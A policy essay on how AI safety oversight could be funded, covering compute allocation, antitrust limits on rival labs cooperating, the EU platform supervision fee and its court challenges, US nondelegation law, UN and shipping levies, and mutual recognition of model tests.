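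If a developer could deduct gifts of compute from a compulsory charge, it would want to deduct them at list price. The ozone fund limits this problem by letting a country make at most 20 percent of its contribution through its own projects. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, relies much more on contributions in kind. Its members supply most of the parts and earn a fixed credit for each one, whatever it cost to make. This stops members from claiming credit for their own cost overruns, but combining parts from many countries has contributed to long delays. An AI fund could reasonably ask for most contributions in cash, accept only the compute its researchers request, and credit the giver with the lowest price at which the fund could have rented it elsewhere.

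### Who gives up the compute

A company that gives safety research more compute has to take it from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. The lab can take the extra compute for safety from serving customers or from capability research.

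If the chips for safety research come from those serving customers, customers get less service now, but better models still arrive on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance. Customers also wait longer for the chips that capability research will free once the lab has finished its most advanced model, so they lose some service either way.

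A lab can take extra safety compute from its present customer service or from capability research. Which source removes more risk for the same loss of service depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use once the work was finished. In Gan's main case, the threshold is 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers could use more than that, delay would deprive them of a lot of service, so the lab should take the extra compute from their present service. If they could use less, the lab should take at least some of it from capability research.

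The answer changes when capability research is already very large, because taking a little compute from it then causes less delay. Gan puts the threshold at 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's accounts imply that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least 73 percent went to research, free users and the company's internal work. Gan concludes from those figures that capability research should supply the extra safety compute.

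That conclusion is fairly fragile. Free users and internal work may account for enough of the 73 percent to bring research below the threshold. The threshold also ranges from 43 to 240 percent, depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, and above 100 percent, capability research is always the cheaper source. Changing the assumed risk of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent doesn't affect the threshold, which is reassuring because nobody knows the true risk.

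The model has no prices, so it can't show who loses money. A lab that takes compute from paying customers loses sales, and its shareholders bear the loss unless it can raise prices. A lab that slows capability research risks falling behind its rivals. Gan infers from Anthropic's statements that the company already sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. If so, a lab would be least willing to volunteer compute from capability research, even where that source would be better for everybody else.

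### What rivals may lawfully share

Developers might be more willing to move compute to safety work if their rivals agreed to do the same, but antitrust law could block such an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared compute as a useful kind of collaboration because it would help smaller labs and keep safety work from losing compute to other uses when chips are scarce.

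A joint fund for outside researchers looks reasonably safe under antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that an existing statute requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than the usual triple. But the statute doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. If three developers each gave $5 million to a fund, customers would hardly notice. If they instead agreed to move a tenth of their compute from customers to safety work, they would have less to sell, and a court might well see that as restricting output.

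Conditional promises have a similar problem. Lawfare quotes an essay in which Anthropic expected to slow or pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A promise like this could help the four developers in the example cooperate, but a joint promise to pause development carries much more legal risk than a joint promise to donate.

Companies also have little official guidance. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does harm mainly by keeping companies from starting projects, which makes the harm difficult to measure. Felstead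 gives a possible example. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, perhaps because they feared regulators, though they may equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets.

Felstead suggests new guidelines or a narrow change to the joint-research statute that would allow limits on output when they demonstrably reduce a risk. A compulsory levy would mostly avoid the problem, because companies that each pay what a law requires aren't making an agreement with one another.

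### Research that also improves the product

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They saw it as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, which became a major commercial success.

Voluntary money tends to go first to safety research that also improves the giver's product. In the four-developer example, each dollar spent on a project returns 40 cents to each developer, so a developer would fund the project without any agreement if it also earned that developer more than 60 cents per dollar in extra sales. Work that only protects other people, such as finding faults in a rival's freely downloadable model, is more likely to need public money or a levy.

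The overlap also makes contributions hard to count. Gan reports that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and that its estimate of safety's share, about 6 percent of research compute, comes from rough labels for one week. In Gan's simulations, not knowing whether safety work also advances capability matters far more than not knowing how productive it is. Gan compared rules that keep the same split of compute throughout. When safety work had no effect on capability, the rule chosen in advance left the risk of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best such rule tested. When safety work did affect capability, the gap was as large as 5.9 points, because safety work that also sped up capability research took less away from customers and the lab could have done more of it.

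The ozone fund partly solves this problem by paying only the extra cost of protecting the ozone layer, not what a factory would have spent anyway. Under the same rule, if a developer spent $100 million on making a model follow instructions reliably, but would have spent $85 million of that just to sell the product, it would get credit for $15 million. But only the developer knows the $85 million figure, and understating it would earn the developer more credit.

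Credit would be easier to give for results that outsiders can use, such as a published method or a set of tests. A committee like the Health Effects Institute's could approve each project and set its credit before the work began, so that a company couldn't relabel past product development as a contribution.

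## Who has the authority to set the charge

A compulsory charge can bring in money that gifts don't, but somebody must have the right to impose it. In the 1630s Charles I of England charged inland counties for the navy without asking Parliament. The navy protected everyone, and the landowner John Hampden could easily afford his bill of 20 shillings, but he refused to pay on principle. The judges sided with the king, seven to five. Many other taxpayers stopped paying anyway, and in 1641 Parliament declared the charge illegal.

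A fair formula for AI safety costs could meet the same resistance. To count as legitimate here, a charge must pass three tests. First, the body that sets it must have lawful authority, meaning a statute or treaty gives it the power and it follows the required procedure. Second, those who pay and those exposed to the risk must both have a say before the amount becomes final. Third, a court or parliament must be able to review the charge. A legitimate charge may still go unpaid if the body that sets it is too weak to collect.

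### The European fee for supervising platforms

The European Union already makes technology companies pay for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as assessing the risk that they spread illegal content. The European Commission supervises them and charges them an annual fee to cover its estimated costs for the following year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the basic fee for each service is

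fee = C × UT / Σ(UT)

where C is the total cost, U rises in proportion to the service's users in the EU, T is the fraction of the year it spent on the list, and the sum covers every service on the list.

The fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of the worldwide profit of the company's whole group, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission divides any amount left unpaid because of the cap among the companies that haven't reached it. Suppose the bill is €50 million and four companies have equal numbers of users, so each starts with a share of €12.5 million. One made a loss and pays nothing. Another made a profit of €10 billion, so it pays its maximum of €5 million. The remaining two pay €22.5 million each, provided each made at least €45 billion.

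BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported a preliminary split of the first year's €45.2 million in which Alphabet and Meta would together pay about €31 million, while X and Amazon would pay nothing. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion the year before but made a loss. Snapchat's owner confirmed that it would not pay either. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Meta's complaint that companies could escape the fee even if they gave the regulator more work. CCIA (2023), a trade association, had anticipated the problem during the public consultation and asked the Commission not to make companies cover one another's unpaid shares, but the Commission kept the rule.

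Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two outside firms, partly because the platforms counted users in different ways. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms. But it considered the method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission had to set it in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission had instead attached the method to each company's bill.

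The judges didn't decide whether profitable companies should have to cover the loss-makers' shares. They let the Commission keep the money until it corrected the mistake, for up to 12 months after the ruling became final, because refunding it could have left the Commission unable to supervise any company. The Commission appealed, so the 12 months didn't start. In March, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed eleven pending court cases over the fee, including new ones from Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando.

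Even so, every company paid its 2025 fee on time, €54.8 million in all. Companies seem willing to pay first and argue later when they can challenge a bill in court, although the interest on late payments must also encourage them to pay on time. The fee does fairly well on the other tests too. Companies can comment on their draft bills, and the public has a voice through the European Parliament, though only indirectly. The Commission also has to publish its accounts. In 2025 its supervision cost €15.7 million less than the €58.2 million it had estimated, and it will account for the difference when it estimates the costs for 2027.

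The EU doesn't appear to have added a similar fee for supervising AI models. The AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models but doesn't charge them for oversight, so the EU budget pays for the AI Office. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 included fees for assessing some high-risk AI systems before sale, but companies would pay these for assessments they had applied for. By comparison, the platform fee paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff in 2025, more than three times as many as the AI Office's safety unit had in the summer of 2026.

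One AI product, ChatGPT, now falls under the platform fee. The Commission classed it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and its new duties apply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Those duties include the fee. If OpenAI reports a loss for 2026, as its third-quarter results suggest it will, its fee cap for 2027 will be zero and other companies will pay for supervising ChatGPT. That supervision won't include testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

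New York could learn from the Commission's defeat before it sends its first assessments under the RAISE Act. A developer would have an obvious complaint if its bill was the first place it saw the formula for its share. State courts don't apply EU law, but the department's assessments would be much safer from legal challenge if it published the formula as a draft rule and took comments.

### What American law allows a private body to do

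American telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Every quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, forecasts what the fund will spend and what the companies will earn from interstate and international services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the two forecasts to calculate the percentage of that revenue each company owes. The rate was about 36 percent for most of 2025.

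Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from letting others make law without giving them an "intelligible principle" to follow. A related doctrine, private nondelegation, bars it from giving government power to a private body that no agency controls. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the telephone charge by nine votes to seven. It reasoned that the combination of Congress handing power to an agency and the agency relying on a private company was unconstitutional, even if each step might be lawful by itself.

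The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress had set both a minimum and a maximum by telling the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for a defined set of services, and didn't have to name a rate or a dollar limit. The private company's role was lawful because it only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that Congress had let an agency decide how much tax to collect.

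Under the ruling, a charge for AI evaluations is fairly safe if Congress describes the work, as the July FRONTIER Act does for its register of developers. Safety research is a harder case because nobody can say how much money is sufficient for studying deception in models. A levy for open-ended research would be safer with a statutory ceiling, such as the one Thomas proposes.

An industry-funded AI regulator would write rules and punish companies that broke them, not just forecast spending, so private nondelegation would matter more. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which companies that mined two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with most of the miners on working hours that would bind everyone else. Four years later it upheld a new law that let coal producers propose prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A scheme in which six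 developers voted on a newcomer's fee would look a lot like the first law, but it would look like the second if they could only propose a fee to an agency.

The agency probably needs the power to change proposals as well as reject them. In 2022 an appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing authority, partly because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't rewrite the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Appeals courts then accepted the rule-making but disagreed about whether the authority could enforce its own rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of the telephone case. Another court held in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a stockbroking firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body might likewise have to wait for an agency to review its decision before barring a model from sale.

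An agency with only a handful of AI experts would struggle to tell whether a private body's $200 million budget was padded, and would probably approve whatever the body proposed, even if it had the legal power to refuse. Congress could also lose influence, because a levy can fund a regulator without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of funding in 2024, when it upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's power to draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. A levy that expired every five years would let Congress review it regularly, though the drug industry has used such renewals to bargain over how the FDA works.

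### When a powerful state refuses

A company that ignores a lawful bill can lose its assets or access to its market, but the United Nations has much weaker penalties for members that don't pay. The General Assembly sets their dues, and each member has one vote regardless of the size of its dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses that vote once its arrears reach the amount of its dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A country that paid half its dues every year would take four years to reach that threshold. Even then, a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its seat and its veto.

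The rule failed its most important test. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo, arguing that the Assembly had no authority to charge for them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were ordinary expenses of the organisation. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went almost a whole session without formal voting. In 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce the rule and reserved the right to withhold its own payments.

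Smaller countries do lose their UN votes over unpaid dues. Iran lost its vote in January 2022, when American sanctions were making it hard to transfer money, and recovered it after South Korea paid about $18 million from Iranian funds frozen there. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget, and the United States owed most of it. The UN's rules made the shortfall worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, even when the money was unspent because they hadn't paid it.

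The proposed carbon charge on shipping has failed, at least for now, despite a good claim to legitimacy. In April 2025 members of the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft by 63 votes to 16. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would have had to buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 per tonne of emissions, depending on how far they fell short, and the money would have gone into a fund to help poorer countries, among others. An existing treaty let members adopt such rules by a two-thirds majority. Island states threatened by rising seas could vote, and the main shipowners' association wanted a global rule.

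The United States called the charge a tax on Americans by an unaccountable UN body, and threatened its supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. In October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. They met again this week and postponed it again. Most countries still backed the basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any compulsory carbon price, and Washington proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

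The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported his view that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later. Members agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Any rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

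The new text is weaker. It would let a shipping company invest in projects that cut emissions, and possibly earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Small island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and had already compromised once. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said they may pursue the issue elsewhere, such as at the International Court of Justice.

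A global charge on AI companies that needs the consent of the US and Chinese governments would be easy to block. The European platform fee is harder to block because the EU can impose it on companies that want European customers without the agreement of their home governments.

### Charging developers that have no vote

Companies can't vote, but their staff, customers and shareholders at home can. A frontier developer in California can complain to its two senators, but it has no elected representative in Brussels. An EU charge on frontier developers would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, so European voters could support a high one while paying little of it themselves. The platform fee is less open to that suspicion, because nearly half of the companies on the EU's list are not American, and several of those are European (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

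Foreign companies routinely pay taxes and inspection fees where they do business, so their lack of political representation there is a bigger problem than the government's legal authority to charge them. The government can partly make up for this by charging no more than the oversight costs, using the same formula for domestic developers, publishing its accounts, and letting foreign companies comment on the amount and challenge it in court. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has no vote in Europe but won its case against the Commission.

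If Congress decides how much testing American models get, people at risk in other countries also have no say. A Brazilian's bank could be hacked with one of those models, for example. By charging American developers for its own tests, Brazil would give its citizens some influence over that risk. That is a good reason to let countries without frontier developers impose charges, as long as they spend the money on testing.

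Governments may be unable to collect the charge even if they have the authority to set it. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The EU has held out better so far but is also under pressure. The US government has asked to join X's appeal against a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). A small country would be wise to charge jointly with others and keep the fee close to its costs, which would give the companies' home governments less to object to.

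### Several bills for similar oversight

A developer may soon face charges from New York, the federal government and several foreign regulators. That isn't unfair if each of them does different work. Suppose, though, that all 50 US states set up an office like New York's, each costing $6 million a year, and six developers split every charge equally. Each developer would pay $50 million a year, mostly for 50 offices to read the same documents. An equal share of CAISI's full budget would be $14 million. Every state could pass all three tests and the total would still be unreasonable. The main bills now in Congress wouldn't prevent this.

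Charges based on worldwide revenue or profit add up fastest when several jurisdictions impose them. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $40 billion. If the United States, the EU and Japan each charged 0.1 percent of that, it would pay $120 million. If each charged 0.1 percent of the revenue earned in its own territory, it would pay at most $40 million, however many other countries joined in. The EU's platform fee has a similar flaw. Its cap limits each bill, but 20 jurisdictions with the same cap could together take 1 percent of a company's worldwide profit.

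American courts test whether a state tax penalizes companies for operating across state lines. They ask whether, if every state adopted the same tax, a company operating in several states would pay more than one operating in a single state. The Supreme Court used this test in 2015 to strike down part of Maryland's income tax. No court could impose it on sovereign countries, but those countries could agree to follow it.

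The EU's charge on shipping emissions, which began in 2024, shows how one government can leave room for others to charge. It covers all the emissions from a voyage between two EU ports but only half from a voyage between an EU port and a foreign one, so the country at the other end can charge for the other half. Shipowners still worry about paying twice for the same emissions, and Gao reports that their association wants any global charge to replace regional ones.

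### Whether to accept another country's tests

Governments could avoid much of the duplication through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the others' tests instead of repeating them. If four governments each built the same basic suite of tests for $40 million, they would spend $160 million in total. If one built it and the other three each spent $5 million checking the work, the total would be $55 million. The four would have to share that cost, or the government that built the suite would be subsidising the others.

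Relying on each other's tests would do more for governments than save money. Very few people can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and four governments would be competing to hire them if each tested models separately. Every extra team with access to a model's weights also gives thieves another chance to steal them. This approach already works for medicines. Since 2019, American and European regulators have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make most kinds of human medicines, which lets them send more inspectors to other countries.

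The case against deferring to a single regulator is that everyone can end up relying on its mistake. Aviation authorities around the world largely trusted the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX by the American regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane while the Americans were still calling it safe, and European officials did their own review before letting it fly again.

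A second team of testers can be worth its cost even when the first is good. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a fault that would do $10 billion of damage, and each team misses such a fault 20 percent of the time. With one team, the expected damage is $20 million. With two independent teams, both miss the fault only 4 percent of the time, and the expected damage falls to $4 million. The second team is worth up to $16 million. If it uses the first team's tests and tools, though, it will tend to miss the same faults and be worth much less.

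Governments also have reasons to be lenient with their own companies, and foreign officials can't check results they never see. CAISI's decision to stop publishing would make it hard for Europeans to rely on its work. A country that relied on foreign tests for years might also lose the ability to run its own, which it would need if it fell out with the government that ran them.

Chemical safety testing could be a model for a sensible compromise. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's laboratory data if the laboratory followed agreed standards, and they audit one another's systems for inspecting laboratories. But each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. AI regulators could share routine results on the same terms and give developers a discount for any tests this made unnecessary. Each regulator should probably keep a small team to test for the risks that worry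 it most, and charge developers only for those tests.
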